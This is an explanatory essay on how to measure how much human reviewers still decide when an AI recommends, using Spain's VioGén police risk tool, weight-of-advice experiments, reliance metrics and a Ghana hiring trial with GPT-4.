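# Measuring how much people still decide when an AI recommends

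## What it means for a person to influence an AI-assisted decision

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes or approves the final choice. A dermatologist may examine a mole with a classifier's result on the screen, and a judge may read a score for the risk of reoffending before ruling on parole. Organisations keep the person there partly for accountability. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that society can hold a human expert legally and ethically responsible in a way it cannot hold an algorithm, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses.

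It is hard to establish how much a person determines the outcome of an AI-assisted decision, because a reviewer who thinks about every case can leave the same paperwork as one who never opens a file.

### From cut-off to outcome

In an office that handles applications for a welfare benefit, for example, managers and developers make several choices before any caseworker opens a file. They choose what the AI predicts, which answers it can give, and the cut-off, which is the score at which its recommendation changes (here, from refuse to approve). The AI then issues a recommendation on each application, meaning whatever the system outputs on a case, such as a label, ranking, estimate or proposed action. A reviewer, the person who makes or approves the final decision after the AI's recommendation, accepts or overrides it, and this determines whether the applicant gets the money.

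People make choices at two points in this sequence, when they design the system and when they review its recommendations. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins in the design, where designers turn need into a predicted cost and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, and an official who moves a cut-off may well settle more cases than any single reviewer. The review is still the natural place to start, since it is the safeguard people usually mean when they promise "a human in the loop".

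Reviewers' roles differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by their place in the chain of causes. They call a required approval a gate, because no decision takes effect until the person acts, and a power of veto a switch, because the system acts unless the person stops it. An influential scale of automation puts a computer that waits for approval one level away from a computer that allows a limited time for a veto, as if they differed only in degree. Baum and Laux think they differ in kind, and the benefits office example supports them. A caseworker who goes home early holds up every payment if approval is required, but lets every recommendation through if the office allows only a veto.

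### What a signature proves

A reviewer can satisfy a requirement for human approval without reviewing anything. Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it fully meets this condition, because no payment is made without the click.

Whether a person influenced an AI-assisted decision can depend on which counterfactual one picks. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing, such as the advice or the reviewer, had been different. For example, a payment would stop without the caseworker's click, but it would still go ahead if the caseworker had a different opinion of the application, because the click never depended on an opinion.

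Residual human influence is how much final outcomes would change if the human input changed and the AI stayed the same. It is "residual" because it is what people still determine after the AI makes its recommendation. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without a judgment that could have led to a different decision. Frequent agreement is not necessarily rubber-stamping. A caseworker who reads a hundred files, forms a view of each and agrees with the AI every time has not rubber-stamped anything, because a different view of any file would have produced a different decision. Baum and Laux make a related point about a supervisor who watches an automatic process closely and never intervenes. The output is the same as it would have been without the supervisor, but the supervisor would have stopped defective output.

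Lawmakers have begun to make the same distinction. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on Baum and Laux's reading a perfunctory click could satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which they take to mean that someone must be prepared and able to intervene. In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's view that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form their own opinion. Drawing on engineering, it adds that the reviewer also needs the permission and practical power to act on that opinion in the time available.

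Human involvement seems to fall short in practice. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, recounts Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms function as rubber stamps. The example closest to the benefits office is in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which warns that caseworkers might approve a system's recommendations without reasoning about the case at all. It proposes random audits, for example to find officials who approve faster than anyone could physically check. Checking approval speed would catch the crudest copying, but not a caseworker who waits a plausible length of time before approving.

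*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists things to verify, including rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and the training they receive. It cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that someone has to read actual cases alongside the numbers.

People who worry that humans will gradually lose control of institutions also have reason to want measurements. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes states in which politicians still nominally decide but look to AI for what to legislate and even for what the law is. It argues that people can address this loss of influence only if they can detect and quantify it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calls for AI developers themselves to report whether their staff form their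 own judgment or rubber-stamp what AI agents propose.

### Agreement, influence and improvement

Discussions of human oversight often mix up three questions: whether the person agreed with the AI, whether the person changed the outcome, and whether the change was an improvement. The answers can differ for the same reviewer on the same day.

Agreement is the easiest thing to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people working with AI advice, eight of which reported an "agreement fraction", the share of decisions in which the person agreed with the AI. A person can have a high agreement fraction by deferring to the AI or by reaching the same answers alone. Telling these apart requires a record of what the person decided before seeing the recommendation. Even with that record, researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's first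 judgment already matched the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build that restriction into their definition. Write y<sup>H</sup> for the person's own answer, y<sup>AI</sup> for the AI's and a for the final decision. The reliance level is then

γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>],

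the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the two answers differ. Cases of initial agreement drop out altogether, and there are a lot of them. Across ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake headlines, Berger and colleagues found disagreement in about 33% of cases. In the other two-thirds, a final decision that matches the AI's is no evidence of deference.

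To change an outcome, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI has to keep their own view after seeing its recommendation. In these datasets people mostly did, so they had plenty of influence. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

It is less clear whether they used that influence well. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which people kept their own answers gives roughly 14 cases per hundred in which they kept a wrong answer against good advice, and roughly 10 in which they kept a right answer against bad advice. Copying the AI in the disputed cases would therefore have produced three or four fewer errors per hundred cases overall. These are averages over very different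 tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone, but the example shows that real influence can make outcomes worse.

Whether AI advice improves decisions also depends on the comparison. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the "loop" metaphor, cites a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. Berger and colleagues also cite Vaccaro, but for the finding that AI advice tends to improve human decisions. Both can be true, since a person with AI advice may decide better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone.

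Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person decides. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level from 0% to 100% gives the same poor score, so it makes no sense to call one level correct. For more ordinary cases, Guo and colleagues split a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Two people with the same reliance level can therefore differ a great deal in how well they decide.

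### The copier, the random overrider and the independent reviewer

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications, of which 500 should be approved. The AI is right on 90% of those that should be approved and 90% of those that should be refused. It recommends approval for 450 applicants who qualify and 50 who do not, and refusal for the other 500. It therefore makes 100 errors, made up of 50 wrong approvals and 50 wrong refusals. Suppose also that three reviewers each consider all 1,000 applications.

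The copier follows every recommendation, so the copier's decisions are 90% correct, the same as the AI's, and would get worse by the same amount if the AI did.

The random overrider reverses 8% of recommendations at random, perhaps to look diligent. Because 90% of recommendations are right, on average 72 of every 80 reversals turn a correct recommendation into a wrong decision, and only 8 correct an error. Accuracy falls from 90% to 83.6%.

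The independent reviewer decides each application before looking at the recommendation and does not change the decision afterward. The decision differs from the recommendation in 80 cases. The reviewer is right in 60 of them and wrong in 20, split evenly between approvals and refusals, and decides 94% of applications correctly.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors created | Correct decisions |
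|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Random overrider | 80 | 8 | 72 | 836 (83.6%) |
| Independent reviewer | 80 | 60 | 20 | 940 (94%) |

"Independent" here refers only to the order of work, because the reviewer is more likely to err on applications the AI also gets wrong. The reviewer errs on 40 of the 100 applications the AI gets wrong, but on only 20 of the 900 it gets right. Berger and colleagues saw the same tendency in real data when they tested a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure beat the usual arrangement of AI as adviser in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but the tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

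People also do not take to deciding before they see an AI's recommendation on their own. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* summarises an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which requiring people to decide first reduced overreliance, but participants preferred and trusted the designs without that requirement.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects or changes. It is 8% for both the random overrider and the independent reviewer, so both have an agreement rate of 92%. Researchers can compute the override rate for tools in daily use, such as the Spanish police's VioGén risk tool, but in the benefits office it doesn't distinguish the worst of the three reviewers from the best. The number of approvals doesn't distinguish them either, since all three approve 500 applications (on average, in the random overrider's case). The reversals in each direction cancel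 out.

Replacing either the random overrider or the independent reviewer with the copier changes 80 outcomes, so both have influence. But the random overrider, who chooses which recommendations to override by chance, approves the other 920 without forming an opinion about those files. The independent reviewer also approves 920 recommendations, but a different first judgment on any of them would have led to a different decision. An auditor who has only the AI's recommendations and the final decisions cannot detect this difference. The auditor would also need, for example, the right answer on each application, a record of first judgments, or an experiment that changes the advice or the reviewer.

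The following sections test each measure on the same three reviewers: one who copies the AI's recommendations, one who overrides them at random, and one who judges each case independently. The test is whether the measure gives the three reviewers different figures, and whether the differences reflect which of them was exercising judgment.

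## Override rates in Spain's VioGén police risk tool

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after a report of violence. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and by January 2025 officers had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments. The software recommends a risk level, and an officer decides whether to keep it. Officers reportedly keep the recommended level in about 95% of cases, an override rate of about 5%.

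### What an officer can change

An officer, never the victim, fills in a form about the case. The 2019 version has 35 indicators, including the use of weapons, death threats and extreme jealousy. The software adds up the weighted answers and compares the total with cut-offs for each risk level. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, which audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version, in which a total of 34 meant medium risk and 35 meant high. The developers chose these cut-offs partly to match the number of cases at each level to police resources.

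VioGén is a fixed formula, and *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) argues that it falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of AI because it does not adapt after deployment. The question of how much the officer still decides applies either way, since an officer receives a recommendation and signs off on it.

The current protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. Each risk level brings compulsory protection measures and a deadline for the next assessment, which is 30 days for medium risk, seven days for high and 72 hours for extreme. The software generates a report for the judge and prosecutor with the level and the answers to every indicator. Officers must also tell the woman her level and the main indicators behind it. They have not always done so. Eticas' *Auditing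 the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of the audit, reports that 35% of women knew their score.

An officer can raise the recommended level but not lower it. The protocol allows an increase when signs that the form does not capture make a higher level necessary for the woman's protection. An officer who thinks the level is too high can only write an observation. Eticas described the same rule in 2022.

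Officers did lower the algorithm's rating in at least one earlier case, which Del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts. The algorithm had rated a woman's risk as low, but Guardia Civil officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without making further enquiries. In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court, held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her properly.

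### Where the 95% comes from

The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas cited it in an audit published on 8 March 2022, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. Eticas could not calculate a new rate because the ministry never granted its request for the data. No newer rate seems to be public.

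Eticas also reports the figure in two different ways, saying in one passage that officers keep the score in 95% of cases and in another that 95% of officers chose not to alter it. These are different measures, because a 5% override rate could come from every officer changing the score in one case in twenty, or from a few officers changing many scores while the rest change none.

VioGén has changed a good deal since 2014. A March 2019 revision added a separate calculation of homicide risk that can raise the risk level automatically, so the software now makes some changes that an officer might once have made by hand. The psychologist in charge of VioGén, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, said the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the new form.

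The 2025 protocol abolished the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The ministry's reason was that some women rated at the lowest level later suffered serious attacks. In 2021, 45% of active cases were at that level. Raising a case from "not appreciated" to "low" used to count as an override, but the software now starts at "low", so the override rate could fall with no change in how officers judge cases.

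Eticas infers from the 95% that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency onto the system". That may be right, but the figure alone is not enough to show it.

### Disagreement and follow-through

An override normally takes two steps. The officer has to disagree with the recommendation, and then has to act on the disagreement. So

override rate = D × F,

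where D is the disagreement rate, the chance that the officer's own view differs from the recommendation, and F is the follow-through, the chance that an officer who disagrees changes it. An override rate of 5% could mean that an officer disagrees in 5% of cases and always acts, or disagrees in 50% and acts one time in ten.

Suppose two officers each assess 1,000 cases. The software's level is too low in 60 of them and right in the other 940. (Cases where it is too high don't matter here, because officers can't lower them.)

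The careful officer reads every file, thinks the level is too low in 50 cases, and raises all 50. The officer is right about 45 of them and wrong about five.

The inattentive officer skims the first page and vaguely feels that the level is too low in 250 cases. It really is too low in 30 of them. Raising a level means more work, so the officer raises only one in five of the 250, without much thought about which. On average, that corrects six levels that were too low and raises 44 that were right.

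| Officer | Disagrees (D) | Acts on it (F) | Override rate | Low levels corrected | Needless raises | Cases at the right level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 (5%) | 100% | 5% | 45 of 60 | 5 | 980 |
| Inattentive | 250 (25%) | 20% | 5% | 6 of 60 | 44 | 902 |

The override rate is the same for both officers. Keeping every recommendation would have left 940 cases at the right level. The careful officer got more cases right than that, and the inattentive officer got fewer. This comparison counts every error equally, which the police might not want to do. The inattentive officer corrected six dangerous underestimates but needlessly raised the level in 44 other cases. Anyone who thinks an underestimate is more than about seven times as bad as a needless raise would prefer this officer to one who keeps every recommendation.

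Knowing D and F separately would distinguish these two officers but would not show which of them was good at the job. A conscientious officer who had sound reasons for 250 disagreements but gave way on 200 of them under pressure from a superior would have the same D and F as the inattentive one.

The formula also assumes that people override only when they disagree. This is true of the independent reviewer in the benefits office, who always acts on a disagreement, but not of the random overrider, who has no opinion about the case.

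### What else moves the rate

A more accurate tool lowers the override rate even if the reviewer does nothing differently. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. If the tool is right 70% of the time, they disagree in 34% of cases (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). If it is right 95% of the time, they disagree in 14%. If the reviewer overrides the tool in half of the disagreements, the override rate falls from 17% to 7%.

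VioGén's accuracy is hard to measure. AlgorithmWatch reports an AUC of between 0.658 and 0.8 from a 2017 study by the system's own team. AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen case with a repeat attack above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Killings are too rare to show whether the risk level in an individual case was right. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues estimate that about 16 of the women killed by partners or former partners each year had made an earlier report, while the software flags an average of nearly 11,000 cases a month as potentially lethal. An auditor also can't judge whether officers were right to raise a risk level just by checking whether the man attacked again, because a higher level brings more protection, which may prevent the attack.

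Disagreeing is often more work than agreeing. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when a reviewer rejects a recommendation. In VioGén, an officer who raises a case from medium to high brings the next assessment forward from 30 days to seven and commits colleagues to further protection measures. If this extra work led the careful officer to act on only 60% of disagreements, the override rate would drop from 5% to 3%, even though the officer was reading the files just as well. Eticas cites a 2020 report that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload.

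Fear of blame can push the override rate either way. An officer who keeps a low score can point to the software if the man attacks again, while one who changes it has to defend a personal judgment. But an officer who fears being blamed for sending a victim home might raise the risk level on little evidence. Deaths have followed scores that police accepted. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in Madrid in 2022, seven weeks after officers accepted a low score.

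When reviewers can override in only one direction, the override rate can miss half or more of their disagreements with the software. If the benefits office let reviewers turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse, the independent reviewer's override rate would fall from 8% to 4%, since the 80 disagreements split evenly between the two directions. VioGén has a clear reason to let officers raise a risk level but not lower it, since lowering a level by mistake can lead to a death. But the 95% agreement rate therefore includes every case in which the officer thought the risk was lower than the software did.

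Officers also influence VioGén's outcomes in ways that the override rate does not count. They decide how to answer each indicator, and they can redo the form as often as necessary until they send the file to the judge, within a 72-hour limit. Redoing the form is meant to replace "don't know" answers with better information. But an officer who thought a score too low could also change a doubtful indicator to "yes" and get a higher level, and the record would show agreement with the software. The protocol also lets officers add protection measures beyond the compulsory ones without changing the risk level.

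### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI

How much reviewers correct a recommendation can also depend on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece for *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, June 2026). Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Half the teachers, chosen at random, read that the mark came from a colleague, and the other half read that it came from an AI grading system.

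The suggested mark was always 5, which was three points off the correct mark. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by 3.

When the mark was too harsh, the average distance was 1.39 points if teachers thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. Teachers removed about 54% of the error when they attributed it to a colleague, but only about 47% of the same error when they attributed it to an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. The unadjusted gap of 0.20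 points is about 14% of that distance.

When the mark was too lenient, the average distance was about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. Teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the mark was too low, but the experiment does not show that they defer to AI in general.

The explanation is less certain than the result. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to how able teachers thought the grader was, but the teachers rated the grader's ability after they had marked the work. The paper also reports that they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions.

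The teachers could easily work out the right mark from the list of correct answers, so the label probably affected whether they acted on a disagreement more than whether they disagreed. The experiment cannot confirm this, because nobody recorded what the teachers thought before they saw the 5. In a similar test, described in *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish physicians for decisions both before and after a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy, which they presented as either an AI prediction or a common dipstick test.

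Other evidence suggests that instructions can affect whether people disagree with an AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned.

An override rate would also have made the result for the teachers less clear, because a teacher who raised the harsh mark from 5 to 6 would count the same as one who raised it to 8, even though the first corrected only a third of the error.

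### When an override rate is useful

The override rate is most useful when the conditions being compared are similar. If the tool, the forms and the mix of cases stay the same and the rate halves in a month, something has changed among the reviewers, and a manager should find out whether the cause was a new target, a staff shortage or a dispute over who takes the blame. That is a reason for Spain's interior ministry to publish the rate every year, with the dates of each change to the system.

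Comparing staff works in the same way if cases reach them more or less at random, but it takes many cases. An officer with a true override rate of 5% would change 10 risk levels in 200 cases on average, but could easily change 5 or 15 by chance.

An override rate of zero is a reason to look more closely at an officer's decisions. An officer who overrides the tool 5% of the time on average has a 36% chance of making no changes in 20 cases, but only a 0.6% chance in 100. A long run without overrides would identify officers who copy the tool's rating, but also careful officers who happened to agree each time. A rate above zero provides very little information on its own, and the same is true of approval rates among people who use AI coding tools. A judge in Wisconsin who departed from a bail recommendation in about 30% of cases may or may not have improved on it.

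Defenders of low override rates can reply that people should rarely overrule an accurate tool. With the 90% reviewer and the 95% tool above, the reviewer is right in 4.5 of every 14 disagreements and the tool in 9.5, so overriding the tool at every disagreement would create about two errors for each one corrected. There is evidence that experts give good tools too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists underweighted them and treated them as independent of their own information.

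The reply is sound, but it justifies a low override rate only for reviewers who can spot the exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists did better when they received contextual information, which an AI may not have. Under VioGén's protocol, officers are similarly supposed to raise the risk level because of signs that the form leaves out. The proper override rate for VioGén therefore depends on how often officers encounter signs serious enough to change the level. The police could estimate this by asking officers to record their own risk level before the software displays its result.

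## Weight of advice in experiments that record a first answer

For decades, psychologists have recorded people's own answers before showing them advice, as the Spanish police could do with VioGén. In a typical experiment, a person estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another estimate and answers again. Researchers call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, which *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) credits to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley.

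The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 units toward the advice, a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they copied it.

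The remaining weight, 0.25 in this case, measures residual human influence. If the person had started 10 higher, at 50, and given the advice the same weight, the final estimate would have been 2.5 higher, at 57.5 instead of 55. This assumes that the weight stays the same however far the advice is from the first estimate, and experimental results on that conflict. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which people gave more weight to advice close to their own estimate and another in which they gave more weight to distant advice. Logg and her co-authors found no effect of distance.

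People usually keep most of their own estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards advisers with a neutral description and 48% towards advisers whose description suggested good advice. If two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best guess is the midpoint, which is a weight of 0.5, so most people take too little advice. The right weight is higher when the advice is better than the person's own estimate.

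### Advice from people and from algorithms

Researchers long believed that people distrust algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described clinicians' scepticism about evidence that simple formulas outperformed them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cited experiments in which people gave human input more weight than algorithmic input, and in their own experiments people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

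Logg and colleagues found the opposite when they gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among people told the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other people. The gap was similar for predictions of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight.

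The findings conflict partly because the experiments compared different things. Some earlier studies compared an algorithm with an expert such as a doctor, or with the participant's own judgment, which people tend to overvalue whoever the adviser is. Dietvorst's participants chose the algorithm more often than their own judgment until they saw it err. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, describe the evidence since then as mixed, with several studies finding no difference between human and artificial advisers.

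### Where the weight of advice misleads

The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It also gives strange results when the two are close. A person who starts at 40, sees advice of 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3. Researchers, including Logg and colleagues, often trim such results, counting anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports one average of trimmed weights that also leaves out rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first estimate.

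*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* mainly uses a different calculation, which fits a single weight to all the rounds together. Each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first answer and the advice. Suppose a person moves 2 units when the advice is 2 away and 4 units when it is 20 away. The two weights, 1 and 0.2, average 0.6, but the single fitted weight is about 0.21. The fitted weight is the better measure of how much advice moved the answers that were far from it.

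Trimming can also make random changes look like advice-taking. Suppose a person ignores the advice but gives a different answer the second time. The first estimate is 40, the advice is 60, and the second estimate is equally likely to be 30 or 50. The weights are −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average 0. Trimming the negative weight to 0 raises the average to 0.25, which is not far below the averages that Bailey and colleagues report for people who were presumably reading the advice.

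An average weight can also hide how individuals behave. If half of a group ignores the advice and the other half copies it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had settled halfway. Love and colleagues recount that when Soll and Larrick plotted the individual weights in their experiments, they found peaks at 0, where people kept their own answer, at 0.5, where they settled halfway, and at 1, where they adopted the adviser's answer. In Love and colleagues' own experiment, simple averaging was the most common strategy. They asked 89 people to judge the mix of blue and orange dots in a display, showed them a bot's estimate and let them answer again, over enough rounds to study each person separately. An office with an average weight of 0.5 would need to look at individual reviewers to find out which of these patterns it had.

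Asking for a first answer may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In the experiment by Buçinca and co-authors, people who had to decide first relied less on wrong AI advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel (2012) had 67 students estimate the calories in 20 foods with the help of other people's estimates. Half of the students knew the food and gave their own estimate first. The other half saw a letter in place of its name, so they had only the advice to go on. The students who gave a first estimate kept it unchanged 52.5% of the time, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for the students who did not know the food.

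In a second study, the students who knew the food did not have to give a first estimate, and their average error was again 76. Being able to form an opinion was apparently enough to make them use the advice poorly, even if they did not write it down. But a caseworker who opens a file with the recommendation already on the screen may never form an opinion. Asking that caseworker for a first answer would show researchers how the office would work if people judged first, which may be quite different from how it works now.

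### Switching between yes and no

When a reviewer can only approve (counted as 1) or refuse (counted as 0), the weight of advice is 1 if the reviewer switches to the AI's answer, 0 if the reviewer keeps a first answer that differs from the AI's, and undefined if the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. Its average is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switches, which Raees and Papangelis call the switch fraction. For decisions with two options, it equals the reliance level γ that Guo and colleagues define.

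The switch fraction does not depend on whether the person or the AI was right. In 2023, Max Schemmer and co-authors proposed two measures that take this into account, and ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use them. Both measures rely on the fact that when two answers are possible and the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name of the outcome |
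|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person stays put:

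relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, relative AI reliance was 34% and relative self-reliance was 80%. Anyone who seldom switches will have a high relative self-reliance. A person who switches in 30% of disagreements, with no idea who is right, has a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 70%. The two figures always add up to 100% for people who switch blindly, so any ability to tell good advice from bad raises the total above 100%. The total in Berger's data is 114%, so people gave up their own answer only somewhat more readily when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

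Scoring the two kinds of case separately can also change an experiment's apparent result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether plain-language explanations help people use AI advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI slightly more overall, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped anyone spot its mistakes.

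Older measures count over-reliance whenever the final answer matches wrong advice, even if the person had already given the same wrong answer. The benefits office's independent reviewer, who never changes a decision after seeing the AI's, would be counted as over-relying on the 40 applications that both the reviewer and the AI get wrong. Schemmer's measures leave such cases out. This is sensible if the aim is to detect deference, but it ignores any harm the AI does by reassuring someone who was already mistaken.

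Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with no stake in the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, mostly online crowd workers.

### Grading job applications with GPT-4

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a field experiment in Ghana that recorded first answers during real hiring. The experiment took place at a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and evaluators grade each from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Applicants who total at least 18 can attend a day of interviews and exercises, where other staff assess them without seeing the essay grades.

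The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three arms. In one, applicants advanced based on the evaluators' grades, and in another, based on grades from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In the third, an evaluator graded each essay, saw GPT-4's grade (half the time with a written rationale) and then entered a final grade, which was the one that counted.

Before evaluators saw GPT-4's answers, they gave the same grade as GPT-4 to only 36% of essays. GPT-4 was more generous in 56% of cases and harsher in 8%. When the two differed, the evaluator's final grade still differed from GPT-4's 80.6% of the time, and Awuah and colleagues count all of these cases as overrides. Evaluators switched to GPT-4's grade in the other 19.4% of disagreements, and overall agreement rose from 36% to 47.7%. Evaluators changed their grade in 28.5% of disagreements, but some of these changes also count as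 overrides, as when an evaluator moves from 2 to 3 after GPT-4 gave a 4.

The evaluators' final grades agreed with GPT-4's nearly half the time. About three-quarters of that agreement existed before they saw its grades, which the final grades alone would not show.

The evaluators were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one. They revised 62% of the time when GPT-4's grade was lower than theirs and 23% of the time when it was higher, usually by about one point. Across all disagreements, they moved a little over a fifth of the distance to GPT-4's grade, a weight of advice near the low end of the range found in laboratory studies.

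Comparing the three arms gives a second estimate of the weight of advice that doesn't depend on first grades. GPT-4 gave applicants 4.2 more points in total than evaluators working alone, after adjustment for differences between applications. Evaluators who saw its grades gave 0.7 more than those working alone, so the advice moved them about 17% of the way to GPT-4's grades.

Their resistance did not lead to better hiring. The table adds the estimated effect of each arm to the rates for evaluators alone.

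| Who set the grade that counted | Reached 18 points | Attended interviews | Received an offer | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 59% | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| Evaluators who saw GPT-4's grades | 65% | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4 alone | 89% | 47% | 38% | 26% |

GPT-4 alone did significantly better than either arm with people in it. The small gain from showing evaluators its grades could be due to chance, but the true effect on offers could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 12 percentage points.

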